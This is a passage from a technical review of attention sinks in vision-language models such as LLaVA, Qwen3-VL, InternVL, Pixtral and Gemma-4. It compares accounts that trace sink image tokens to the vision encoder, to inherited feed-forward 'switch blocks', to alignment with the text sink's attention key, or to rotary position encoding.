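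### Choi and colleagues' classification

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, turned the distinction into a classification that assigns every image token to exactly one group. They call the two kinds V-sinks and L-sinks, for the vision encoder and the language model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the rules are:

- A token is an encoder-born sink if its value in dimension 650 of the encoder is at least 60 in the encoder's second-to-last layer. It keeps this label through every layer of the language model.
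- A token is a language-model-born sink in a given layer if it is not encoder-born and its value in dimension 2533 of the language model is at least 20 in that layer.
- All other image tokens are ordinary.

The 20 in the second rule is a plain value, whereas Kang and colleagues' 20 is a ratio, so the two rules can select different tokens.

Across 300 photographs, Choi and colleagues counted an average of 2.6 sinks per image from the vision encoder and about 7 that formed in the language model, which appeared at layer 2 and stayed through the last layer. Both cut-offs used to identify sinks fall in clear gaps between sinks and ordinary tokens. In the encoder, ordinary tokens have values below about 50 in dimension 650, while sinks start at about 70. Neither cut-off uses attention, so Choi and colleagues measured it separately and found that both kinds of sink received far more per token than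 ordinary tokens did.

This partly explains why some patches become sinks and others do not. The encoder determines two or three of the sinks in each image. The other seven or so look ordinary in the encoder's output, at least by this measure, so why they become sinks remains unexplained.

Choi and colleagues also describe what the projector does to a high-norm token. In the encoder, its length comes largely from one enormous entry. The projector's first step multiplies the encoder's vector $v$ by a matrix $W$ with columns $w_d$, which gives

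$$Wv = v[650]\,w_{650} + \sum_{d \neq 650} v[d]\,w_d$$

The large entry multiplies a whole column of the projector's matrix, which spreads it over all the output dimensions. The projector, unlike the encoder's layers, doesn't add its input back to its output, so nothing restores the original peak. The token reaches the language model as a vector with a large norm but no single dominant dimension.

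This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, who found peaks in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. But Choi and colleagues describe the tokens as they enter the language model, and Luo and colleagues looked at them near its end, so the peaks could form in between. According to the equation, all sink tokens from the encoder contain a large multiple of the same column $w_{650}$, so they resemble each other on entry, and the language model could learn to produce the peaks in response to what they share.

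The two kinds of sink may have more in common than their names imply, judging by Choi and colleagues' counts. At layer 2, their histogram shows 2,744 image tokens above the cut-off in dimension 2533, or 9.1 per image. That is about two more than the number of language-model-born sinks they report. The definition of those sinks excludes encoder-born sinks, and adding the 2.6 encoder-born sinks per image brings the total close to 9.1. If the exclusion explains the difference, most encoder-born sinks also have a large value in dimension 2533.

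Such a value could easily leave φ low if the hidden state has a large norm. A value of 20 gives a φ of 20 in a hidden state with a norm of 64, where the root mean square is 1, but a φ of only 2 in one with a norm of 640. Encoder-born tokens have large norms, so they could carry the language model's own signature and still fail Kang and colleagues' test.

Ngnawé and colleagues use another definition, counting an image token as a sink from the encoder only if it enters the language model with a value of at least 100 in one of the language model's sink dimensions. A token with a large norm but no peak, as Choi and colleagues describe it, would not qualify. The papers can therefore give different counts of sinks from the encoder even if their measurements agree.

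### A model in which the two kinds overlap

Choi and colleagues tested their classification on a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines a SigLIP encoder with the language model Qwen2-7B. LLaVA-OneVision splits each image into an overview and several crops and encodes each separately. The relevant dimension is 1076 in the encoder, with a cut-off of 40, and 458 in the language model, with a cut-off of 50.

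The general pattern held. Encoder-born sinks, about 20 per image across all crops, had the longest hidden states and received the most attention, followed by language-model-born sinks and then ordinary tokens. Layers 4 to 18 each had one to five language-model-born sinks. From layer 19 the count rose to between 50 and 100, which Choi and colleagues dismiss as an artefact because hidden states grow in the later layers of this model and the fixed cut-off starts to catch ordinary tokens.

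The evidence for a separation between the two kinds was weaker. By layer 4, the feed-forward network had written a massive activation into dimension 458 of both, so the encoder-born sinks also had the language model's signature. The language-model-born sinks already stood out in the encoder, with raised values in encoder dimensions 192 and 833. They entered the language model with longer vectors than ordinary tokens, but shorter than those of the encoder-born sinks.

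Choi and colleagues conclude that the classification carries over to LLaVA-OneVision. The ranking by length and attention does, but the idea of two separate origins is harder to maintain because the encoder marks both kinds of token in advance and the language model then writes to the same dimension in both. The two kinds differ mainly in the encoder dimension where they stood out. A token with a large value in dimension 1076 counts as encoder-born, while one marked only in 192 or 833 counts as language-model-born.

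## The view that an inherited block inside the language model writes the extreme values

In a third account of sink image tokens, Ngnawé and colleagues argue that a text-only language model already contains layers whose feed-forward network can write a massive activation in a single step. Training with images then determines whether any image token reaches such a layer in a state that sets it off. Such a layer is called a switch block, and the input direction that sets it off is its trigger direction.

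### How a feed-forward network writes a huge number

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out this step for text. (The first author is Shangwen Sun, not the Mingjie Sun of the 2024 paper on massive activations.) In LLaMA-type models, the feed-forward network takes the rescaled hidden state $\tilde{x}$ and computes

$$\text{FFN}(\tilde{x}) = W_{\text{down}}\,h(\tilde{x}), \qquad h(\tilde{x}) = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{x}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde{x})$$

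The gate and up matrices each turn the 4,096 entries of $\tilde{x}$ into 11,008. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry. The down-projection matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product $h$ back to 4,096 dimensions. Each dimension $d$ has a row $w_d$ in this matrix, and the network adds $w_d \cdot h$ to that dimension.

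In LLaMA-2-7B, three things come together at the sink dimensions. The row $w_d$ has a few abnormally large entries. For the inner units that these entries multiply, the gate and up weights point in almost the same direction, so each unit in effect multiplies a number by itself. And for the tokens in question, SiLU changes almost nothing. The output is therefore close to a square:

$$\text{FFN}(\tilde{x})[d] \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2 = \lambda D \cos^2(s, \tilde{x})$$

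Here $s$ is the trigger direction, a unit vector, and $\lambda$ is a fixed gain. The second step holds because rescaling gives every $\tilde{x}$ a length of $\sqrt{D}$, if we count the learned factors as part of the gate and up matrices. The block adds 100 times as much to a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 as to one whose cosine is 0.05.

All the sink dimensions of a model have nearly the same trigger direction. This explains why dimensions 1415 and 2533 rise together in a nearly fixed proportion. In LLaMA-2-7B, rows with such a high gain occur only in layer 2, which writes the massive activation, and layer 31, which cancels it by writing the opposite value.

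The first token of a text reaches the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. Attention then reduces to a fixed matrix multiplication, which moves the token towards $s$. In seven LLaMA and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed a massive activation when Sun, Canziani and colleagues put it in first position, and few tokens did so anywhere else. Full stops and line breaks reach the trigger direction in a similar way. Their word vectors are unusually long after RMSNorm, which makes them attend to themselves in many early heads, as the first token does.

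Extreme values can form without the squaring. The same researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward designs. The largest value was 3,818 with the standard design and 3,369 with an older design that has no gate. It still reached 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with extra attention layers in place of the feed-forward networks, but in those two models the values built up over many layers.

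### The single-layer account of text models

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives a larger role to the RMSNorm before the feed-forward network. Its main example is Qwen3-4B, where the first token's massive activation appears in layer 7. In earlier layers, RMSNorm gives the first token's vector about the same length as the others. In layer 7, it makes the first token's vector much longer, because that vector's values lie mostly in dimensions with large learned factors. The feed-forward network then amplifies it. The paper concludes that the feed-forward network is the main cause of the massive activation and that RMSNorm regulates the scale.

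This is compatible with the squaring account, which absorbs the learned factors into the gate and up matrices, so the trigger direction already includes their effect. The factors have to be included, because when Ngnawé and colleagues left them out, the quadratic formula gave directions at right angles to the real trigger.

The papers also agree on the location. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the extreme values to layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and Ngnawé and colleagues trace them to the same layer in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, layers 4 and 5 both write them.

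### A second switch for image tokens

Ngnawé and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in image tokens. In ten of their 25 models, some images produce an image token with a massive activation by the strict criterion $\Psi \ge 1{,}000$. One layer raises the token's value from the tens to the thousands. In nine of the ten, this layer is deeper than the one that writes the text sink's value.

| Base language model | Vision-language models | Number of layers | Layer that writes the text sink's value | Layer that writes the image token's value |
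|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B | 36 | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, Molmo2-8B | 36 | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen3-14B | InternVL3.5-14B | 40 | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B | 64 | 7 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 7 | 39 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Pixtral-12B | 40 | 3 | 3 |

Layer 17 writes the extreme values in all three models based on Qwen3-8B, even though they come from three different developers. This is hard to explain unless the models inherited the layer's role from the base model. The weights also support inheritance. Across the Qwen-based models, the row that writes to the sink dimension is almost identical to the base model's (cosine 0.997), and the trigger directions have cosines of 0.94 to 1.00 with the base model's. Ordinary text hardly triggers this write, however. Over 100 prompts, layer 17 of Qwen3-8B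 never added more than 6.9 to the sink dimension of any token after the first.

Of the 722 layers in 18 text-only models, 237 could write more than 5,000 into a sink dimension given the right input. Ngnawé and colleagues call these layers candidate blocks. Qwen3-4B has ten. The last one could write about 263,000 but writes about zero to image tokens, while layer 17 could write about 38,000 and writes about 7,300. The future sink's cosine with the trigger is clearly positive at layer 17 and zero or negative at the other nine candidates. In the models based on Qwen3-32B, image tokens pass through 15 candidate blocks between the text switch and the image switch.

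Training with images determines whether a token gets close to a trigger. Ngnawé and colleagues developed two rules for predicting from the text-only model alone whether image tokens become massive. One predicts that they do if the text switch is in layer 5 or later, and the other if some layer in the middle third of the network can write at least about 65,700. Both rules correctly sorted the 13 base models used to develop them, but both wrongly predicted massive activations for InternVL3-14B, which had none in 300 images, and no massive activations for Pixtral-12B, which had them in nearly every image. Ngnawé and colleagues' tests on text-only base models also support a role for training with images, but they don't show which part of that training matters: the encoder, the projector, the data or the optimisation.

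### Finding the trigger direction

Ngnawé and colleagues define the trigger direction as the input of length one that makes the feed-forward network write the most into the sink dimension:

$$t = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\; s_d\, w_d \cdot h(u)$$

Here $s_d$ is the sign ($+1$ or $-1$) of the value the layer writes, and $h(u)$ includes the rescaling step. The search for $t$ starts from several random directions and from the solution of the quadratic formula, improves each by gradient ascent for 300 to 500 steps, and keeps the best. It uses only the layer's weights and $s_d$, which comes from a run of the model. In the Qwen-based models, the sign was the same in all 765 runs checked.

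The result closely matches the quadratic formula, with cosines of at least 0.999, provided that one picks the right solution. The choice matters more at the image switch than at the text switch. At the text switch of Qwen3-8B, one direction has 41 times the gain of the next, so the right solution is clear. At the image switch, the largest gain in magnitude is −39.5, and the largest positive gain is 19.5. The layer writes a positive value, so the right direction is the one with a gain of 19.5.

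The quadratic formula can also be checked against the values that the layers write. Multiplying the largest possible write by the square of the future sink's cosine should give roughly the actual write:

| Model | Largest possible write | Cosine with the trigger | Predicted write | Measured write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37,895 | 0.40 | 6,100 | 6,736 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37,895 | 0.42 | 6,700 | 5,786 |
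| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79,635 | 0.28 | 6,200 | 6,092 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79,635 | 0.43 | 14,700 | 12,275 |

The predictions are within about 20%, which is good for a formula with no adjustable numbers, especially since two of the cosines come from only five or six images.

Few tokens align closely with the trigger. At the input to the switch block, the future sink has a median cosine with the trigger between 0.06 and 0.62, depending on the model, while 99% of the other tokens stay below 0.05 in most models. The future sink is the best-aligned token in 75% to 100% of the images that produce a massive activation, except in Molmo2-8B, where the figure is 44%, partly because that model typically has seven future sinks per image. In eight of the ten models, the alignment is close to zero until one or two layers before the switch.

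### Why image tokens pass the text switch

The text switch responds to the first token almost regardless of which word it is. To test whether it also responds to image tokens, Ngnawé and colleagues fed single vectors to the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B, each in first position. Word vectors in this model have a length of about 1.1, and image tokens a length of about 40.

| Vector in first position | Length | Share that develops a massive activation |
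|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 1.1 | 100% |
| Image tokens | 39.6 | 0.5% |
| Image tokens, shortened | 1.1 | 100% |
| Word vectors, lengthened | 39.6 | 3.0% |
| Random vectors | 1.1 | 100% |

The first six layers add vectors with a combined length of 20 to 34 to the hidden state, and for a token in first position these point towards the trigger. An input vector of length 1.1 has almost no influence on the sum, so the hidden state at layer 7 has a cosine of 0.88 with the trigger, whatever the input's direction. An input vector of length 40 keeps its direction and passes.

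In four of the ten models, the length of image tokens only partly explains why they rarely develop massive activations. Random vectors of the same length developed them in 89% to 98% of cases, while real image tokens did so in at most 8%. The direction of image tokens must also keep them from triggering the text switch in these models.

### Image sinks depend on the text sink

The image token's massive activation comes later than the text sink's, and it also depends on it. Before the text switch, the future sink puts 5% to 33% of its attention on the text sink in most models. After the switch this rises to 51% to 79%. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked this attention from the text switch to the image switch, the image token's massive activation disappeared in 75% to 100% of images in eight models. In InternVL3.5-38B it disappeared in two of the three images available. (The test doesn't apply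 to Pixtral-12B, where one layer writes both.)

Attending to the text sink protects the future sink's hidden state, because the text sink has a short value vector and adds very little to it. When this attention is blocked, most of the weight moves to other image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the share on image tokens rises from 26% to 93%. Their value vectors are about two to six times as long as the text sink's, so attention adds much more to the future sink's hidden state. By the time the token reaches the switch, its state has changed substantially and no longer lines up with the trigger.

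The evidence is less clear on whether the text sink's own massive activation has to be present. In another test, Ngnawé and colleagues set the text sink's extreme values to zero and left the attention unblocked. The image token's massive activation still formed in every image in Molmo2-8B and in 82% of images in InternVL3.5-4B, but in only 5% in InternVL3.5-14B.

### Tokens that share least with the rest of the image

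The trigger shows which token will become massive only just before it happens. To predict it earlier, Ngnawé and colleagues looked at the image tokens as they enter the language model. For each token $x_i$, they averaged all the other tokens of the image to get $m_{-i}$, and measured how far $x_i$ extends in that common direction:

$$p_i = \frac{x_i \cdot m_{-i}}{\|m_{-i}\|}$$

The shared part $p_i$ equals the token's length times its cosine with the average of the other tokens, so $p_i$ is small when the token is short, points away from the rest, or both.

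Future sinks tend to have the smallest shared parts. Depending on the model, 43% to 97% of them fall in the lowest tenth of their image's tokens, compared with 10% by chance. The median AUC over the ten models is 0.893, which means a future sink has a smaller shared part than a randomly chosen other token about 89% of the time. Length alone gives 0.850, and direction alone gives 0.824.

The rule narrows down which tokens may become sinks but does not identify them exactly. Catching 95% of the future sinks in a typical model means also admitting 28% of the other tokens, or about 70 in an image of 256 tokens. The shared part predicts sinks better than both length and direction in only five of the ten models. Direction alone works slightly better in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and length does in Qwen3-VL-32B and Molmo2-8B.

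In most models, a token's starting vector makes it eligible to become a sink, and its later interactions with other tokens largely determine whether it does. Ngnawé and colleagues swapped the future sink's hidden state with that of another token and checked whether the massive activation moved with it. When they did this one layer before the switch, the activation moved in 63% to 100% of images in nine of the models. When they did it at the input to the language model, the results varied much more, from 85% of images in Qwen2.5-VL-32B to only 11% in InternVL3.5-8B.

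### Moving the massive activation to a chosen place

If a small shared part makes a token eligible for the massive activation, reducing that part in some tokens should draw the activation to them. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this by shrinking the token vectors in one region of the image to a tenth of their length before they entered the language model. The region was either a quarter of the image or a block of 25 tokens, which is about a tenth of the image in most models. They also tried a more specific edit that reduced the shared part but restored each vector's original length. For images that had a massive activation, the table gives the proportion in which it landed inside the region.

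| Model | Quarter, no edit | Quarter, less shared but same length | Quarter, shrunk | Block of 25 tokens, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11% | 28% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17% | 28% | 56% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11% | 30% | 79% | 33% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 19% | 29% | 35% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11% | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 14% | 21% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 11% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
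| Pixtral-12B | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0% |

In the first six models, a token chosen at random would fall in the small block about 10% of the time. Shrinking the block makes the massive activation clearly more likely to appear there in three of these models, has a weaker effect in two, and has no effect in InternVL3.5-14B. When only one token was shrunk in InternVL3.5-8B, the massive activation appeared on it in 5% of images, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

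Shrinking a token lowers its shared part but also makes it one of the shortest in the image, so the edit that keeps the length fixed is a better test of the least-shared rule. In most models, that edit has a much smaller effect than shrinking, and shortness seems to account for much of shrinking's effect. Ngnawé and colleagues interpret the result similarly, proposing that low sharing makes a token a candidate for the massive activation, which then appears in the shortest candidate. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the fixed-length edit has the larger effect. In Pixtral-12B, neither edit has an effect, probably because the massive activation rarely moves. It is in the second patch of the bottom row in 96% of images.

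Some of these massive activations are also new rather than relocated. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 9 of the 150 test images had one before the edit, and 28 had one after a quarter of the image was shrunk. In about 22 of those 28 images, the massive activation was in the shrunken quarter, so at least 13 of those 22 images had none before.

### The second feed-forward network in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5-7B isn't among the ten models, but its sink image tokens also get their large values from a feed-forward network. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) selected sink image tokens by Kang and colleagues' rule and compared them with the beginning-of-sequence token after each attention and feed-forward step. Their similarity to that token jumped right after the feed-forward network of layer 2, and the image tokens most similar to it at that point remained among the most similar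 in later layers. Weaker signs of similarity appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 1 and the attention step of layer 2.

This similarity alone adds little to what massive activations already imply, because two vectors dominated by the same two entries in the same proportion are almost parallel. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports a more informative experiment in its supplement, in which the sink image tokens skipped the feed-forward network of layer 2. The tokens then stayed much less similar to the beginning-of-sequence token and received markedly less attention. This is direct evidence that the layer helps make them sinks, which Kang and colleagues had only conjectured. Choi and colleagues also attribute the sinks that arise in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B to early feed-forward networks.

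In this model, image tokens activate the same mechanism as the text sink, but less strongly. If the written value grows with the square of a token's cosine with the trigger, the more than sixfold difference between the two values means that the image tokens' alignment with the trigger is roughly 40% of the text sink's.

LLaVA-1.5-7B also has no powerful second switch halfway through the network. In the middle third of its base model, Vicuna-7B, no layer could write more than 202 into the sink dimension, even with the best possible input, compared with about 162,000 in Qwen3-8B. Kang and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis of LLaVA-1.5-7B could therefore hardly have revealed a separate switch for image tokens.

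## The view that a sink is defined by its attention key

An attention head compares queries with keys, so a massive activation can make a token a sink only through the token's key. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) argue from this step that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, regardless of the size of the token's hidden state.

### Choosing sinks by attention alone

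Zhang and colleagues studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. They used V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking the object each question asks about. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times as much attention from the question as the average image token. This rule uses neither hidden states nor keys, so it is a fair test of both. When they replaced the question with a generic prompt, 73% to 92% of the tokens that were sinks under either prompt were sinks under both.

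Most of the measurements come from each model's peak layer, where the sinks take their largest share of the attention on the image. The search for this layer skips the first quarter of the network. Seven models count as sink-bearing because their share at the peak exceeds 15%. The other three are the two models with 2 billion parameters and InternVL3-8B, which has the same encoder as the sink-bearing InternVL3.5-8B.

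A factor of 100 is much harder to reach when an image has fewer tokens. Qwen3-VL turns a V\* photograph into about 3,300 image tokens, so a sink needs about 3% of the attention on the image. In LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 image tokens, a sink would need 17%, but the sinks that Luo and colleagues measured there average just over 1%. None of the ten models is a LLaVA model, and many of LLaVA's sinks might not qualify under this rule.

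### The centred cosine

To measure whether two keys point the same way, Zhang and colleagues use a cosine with one correction:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_{t} - \bar{k})}{\|k_j - \bar{k}\|\,\|k_{t} - \bar{k}\|}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_t$ is the text sink's key, and $\bar{k}$ is the mean of all image keys. This value is computed for each set of keys in a layer, and the results are averaged. A value of 1 means that the token's key and the text sink's key differ from the mean image key in exactly the same direction.

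The reason for subtracting the mean lies in the softmax. For a query $q_i$, the ratio between the weights of two image tokens $j$ and $m$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{\alpha_{i,m}} = \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Anything shared by all image keys cancels out, so it cannot explain why one image token gets more attention than another, though it would still raise or lower the ordinary cosine of every image token.

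At the peak layer, the median sink has a centred cosine of 0.95 to 1.00 in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral, and 0.56 to 0.87 in Gemma-4. Ordinary image tokens have a centred cosine near zero.

### How it compares with other detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested six features by their AUC, the probability that a sink scores higher on the feature than another image token. Across the seven models with sinks, the centred cosine had a mean AUC of 99.9% and a minimum of 99.0%. The ordinary cosine did almost as well, with a mean of 99.0% and a minimum of 94.0%. The norm of the hidden state had a mean of 80.1% and a minimum of 25.0%. Shortness of the value vector, shortness of the key and low variation in a token's scores across the question each failed in at least some models.

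| Model | Sinks per image | Their share of attention on the image | AUC, centred cosine | AUC, hidden-state norm | Sinks among the top-ranked tokens, centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 66% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.9 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 24% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.4 | 63% | 100% | 93% | 61% |
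| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.7 | 66% | 100% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2.6 | 81% | 99% | 25% | 7% |

The norm's low average is entirely due to Gemma-4. In the other four models, its AUC is within about a point of the centred cosine's.

The last column takes as many top-ranked tokens as the image has sinks and gives the proportion that are sinks. In the Gemma-4 models, the centred cosine separates sinks from most other tokens but is a poor way to find them. Each picture has about 1,080 image tokens, so a token can outrank 99% of them and still have ten ranked above it.

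The comparison doesn't include φ, so how it would perform on Gemma-4 is unknown. Zhang and colleagues treat the hidden-state norm as the signature that Kang and colleagues used, but the norm measures the overall length of a token's hidden-state vector, which φ divides out. The sinks in Gemma-4 have norms within a factor of two of the median at every depth, which probably rules out values a thousand times the typical size. A φ of 20 is still possible, because in 4,096 dimensions such a peak makes the vector only about 5% longer.

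In the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral, massive activations and key alignment appear to be two steps of one process. After RMSNorm, an image token with the same massive activations as the text sink points in nearly the same direction as that sink, so their keys are nearly aligned too. The timing is also consistent with this, since the sinks in Qwen3-based models appear about halfway through the network, roughly where Ngnawé and colleagues located the switch for image tokens in the 4B and 8B models. In Pixtral-12B, both groups found one token that stays in the same place in the grid.

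A long key can't explain the attention that either the image sinks or the text sink receives. In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the image sinks have some of the shortest keys in the image, and *SinkRouter* (2026) reports that the beginning-of-sequence token also has a short key.

### Removing the direction and writing it in

A detector shows only that alignment and attention occur together. To test for a causal link, Zhang and colleagues used 20 images and edited keys at the peak layer of each of the four non-Gemma-4 models that have sinks.

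In the first test, they selected every image token whose key had an ordinary cosine similarity above 0.5 with the text sink's key, and removed the key's component along the text sink's key. As a control, they removed the component along a random direction instead. In the second test, they picked eight image tokens at random and replaced their keys with the text sink's key or, as a control, with a random key of the same length. The table gives the edited tokens' share of the attention on the image.

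| Model | Aligned tokens, before | Sink direction removed | Random direction removed | Eight random tokens with the text sink's key | Eight random tokens with a random key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 0% | 66% | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0% | 74% | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 0% | 35% | 96% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 25% | 49% | 91% | 64% |
| Pixtral-12B, corrected | 49% | 0% | 49% | 91% | 1% |

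Pixtral needs a correction because its image keys as a group point away from the text sink's key, so a key with no component along the sink direction still stands out. When the researchers removed the direction from random ordinary tokens in Pixtral, those tokens' share rose from 0% to 56%. The correction sets the component to the median of the image keys instead of zero. A random key then never gives the eight tokens more than 9% in any of the four models. The Pixtral result also supports the centred definition, because the effect depends on a key's position relative to the other image keys.

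The second test is less informative than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues' results are about what the attention formula predicts. A token's score depends only on the query and the key, so a token with the text sink's key should get about as much attention as the text sink. Suppose the text sink has 70% of the attention weight and all the image tokens together have 20%. Eight copies of the text sink's key would then receive 560 / 580, or 97%, of the attention on the image.

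The removal test is more informative, because the sinks lose all their attention when only this direction is removed from their keys. But its control, removing a random direction, is easy to pass. In a key of 128 numbers, a common size, a random direction accounts on average for less than 1% of the squared length, whereas the sink direction accounts for at least a quarter in every token selected.

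Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, used a stricter control in a related experiment on four models. They took one image or question token at a time and multiplied the part of its key along the text sink's direction $u$ by a factor $\alpha$. This changes the token's score by

$$\Delta z_j = (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{(k_j \cdot u)(q \cdot u)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Most queries at the end of the prompt have a positive $q \cdot u$, so amplifying a token's component along $u$ should raise the attention it receives if the component is positive and lower it if the component is negative. Both effects appeared on average in all four models and persisted through later layers. Random edits of the same size, at right angles to $u$, separated the two groups of tokens much less.

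The sink direction therefore also affects how much attention ordinary tokens get. This evidence suggests that alignment with it varies by degree, and sink image tokens may simply be the most aligned tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also copied either the text sink's key or its value to another token near the start of the prompt, while blocking attention to the original sink. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the key raised that token's share of attention from about 0.02% to between 3% and 5%. Copying the value made almost no difference.

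When Zhang and colleagues applied the median version of their edit at every layer, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points in the same four models. The queried object gained no attention, and the answers barely changed. The researchers describe the image sinks' attention as borrowed from the text sink. The softmax would produce much of this effect by itself, because weight taken from one token goes to the others in proportion to what they already have, and the text sink has the most.

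### Gemma-4, where the question cannot reach the text sink

Most layers of Gemma-4 use a sliding window, so a token can attend only to a limited number of tokens before it. About 1,080 image tokens separate the question from the opening text, which contains the text sink, so the question can't attend to that sink in these layers. Only seven or eight layers in each model have no window. A few image tokens take most of the attention on the image in the windowed layers, but no image token takes a large share in the layers where the question can attend to the text sink.

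Zhang and colleagues propose that these image tokens replace the missing text sink. They tested this on 100 images by cutting the image tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fit inside the window. In the windowed layers of Gemma-4-12B, the opening text then received 49% of the question's attention, up from zero. The image's share fell from 60% to 14%, and the strongest image token's share fell from 10% to 3%. The two smaller models changed in a similar way.

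The attention spread over the opening text, however, and little of it went to the token that acts as the text sink in the layers without a window. In two of the three models, the strongest image token kept about the same share of the attention that remained on the image. The test therefore supports the idea that the image absorbs attention the text would otherwise get, but it doesn't explain why that attention concentrates on a few tokens. Using fewer tokens also makes the image coarser, which could have affected the results.

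Gemma-4's sinks also have value vectors of ordinary length. In the other four sink-bearing models, the sinks' contribution to a head's output has 3% to 16% of the norm of the whole output. In Gemma-4 it has 100% to 120%. (A share above 100% is possible because contributions from other tokens can partly cancel it.)

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found a similar contrast among the sinks of vision encoders. In the largest DINOv2 model, some sinks have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so a head can output almost nothing by attending to them. Others have value vectors of normal length and add nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them. Gemma-4's image sinks resemble the second kind.

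The key-based definition also has the least support in Gemma-4. In the first quarter of the network, which the search for the peak layer skips, the sinks' centred cosine stays below 0.4. In Gemma-4-12B, these early sinks take about as large a share of attention as the later ones. The key edit barely reduces the strongest token's share, from 41% to 39% in Gemma-4-E2B and from 15% to 13% in Gemma-4-12B, but it skips any layer in which more than 2% of the image tokens pass the threshold, so it may have missed some sinks. In Gemma-4's later layers, alignment accompanies sink attention, but there is little evidence that alignment causes it.

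The other important gap in the evidence concerns LLaVA. The sinks that Luo and colleagues trace to the vision encoder have faint peaks in different dimensions from the text sink's, so if their keys align with the text sink's, the shared massive activation may not be the reason. Comparing the two sets of keys in LLaVA-1.5-7B would be a simple test of the definition.

### Rotary position encoding as a rival explanation

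*What Drives Attention Sinks?* (Xiaofeng Zhang, Yuanchao Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives position a larger role. According to Ngnawé and colleagues' summary, the paper attributes sink image tokens to massive activations combined with a decay of attention over the image sequence. The decay comes from rotary position encoding, which most current language models use to track word order.

The method rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score before scaling is

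$$(R_i\,q_i) \cdot (R_j\,k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\,k_j)$$

so position enters only through the distance between the two tokens. Different pairs of entries rotate at different speeds. Over long distances they fall out of step, and the score tends to shrink. Image tokens enter the sequence row by row, which puts the bottom right of the picture closest to the question. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) reports that text tokens do favour image tokens from that region.

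Decay alone would make attention change gradually across the image. Attention to two neighbouring patches in a row decays almost equally because they are only one position apart, yet one may get hundreds of times as much attention as the other. Decay would also have the same effect on every picture of a given size, whereas in most models the positions of sinks vary between pictures. This is presumably why the account also relies on massive activations.

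Experiments on text-only models are also evidence against rotary encoding as the main cause of sinks. Gu and colleagues trained small models with several kinds of position encoding, and one with none, and all of them developed sinks. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) rotated the first token's key in five trained models as if the token were at a random later position. In LLaMA-2-7B, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 93.1% to 92.7%, and the largest drop in any model was 2.4 percentage points. By contrast, when they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.7% to 84% in LLaMA-2-7B.

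These results don't settle the matter for images. Kiya and colleagues changed only the key's position and used texts of 64 tokens, whereas thousands of positions can separate an image patch from the question.

The rotary account and the key account conflict only over which factor makes a token a sink. Both factors can contribute to the same attention score, with decay shifting attention towards the end of the image and key direction raising it for a few tokens. Position still seems to have some effect after the key edit. In the late layers of every model that Zhang and colleagues tested, the most-attended image token still lay on the outer edge of the grid several times more often than chance would predict. A more direct test would give the same image tokens new position numbers. If the same patches remained sinks, decay could play only a minor part.

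## Which tokens count as massive

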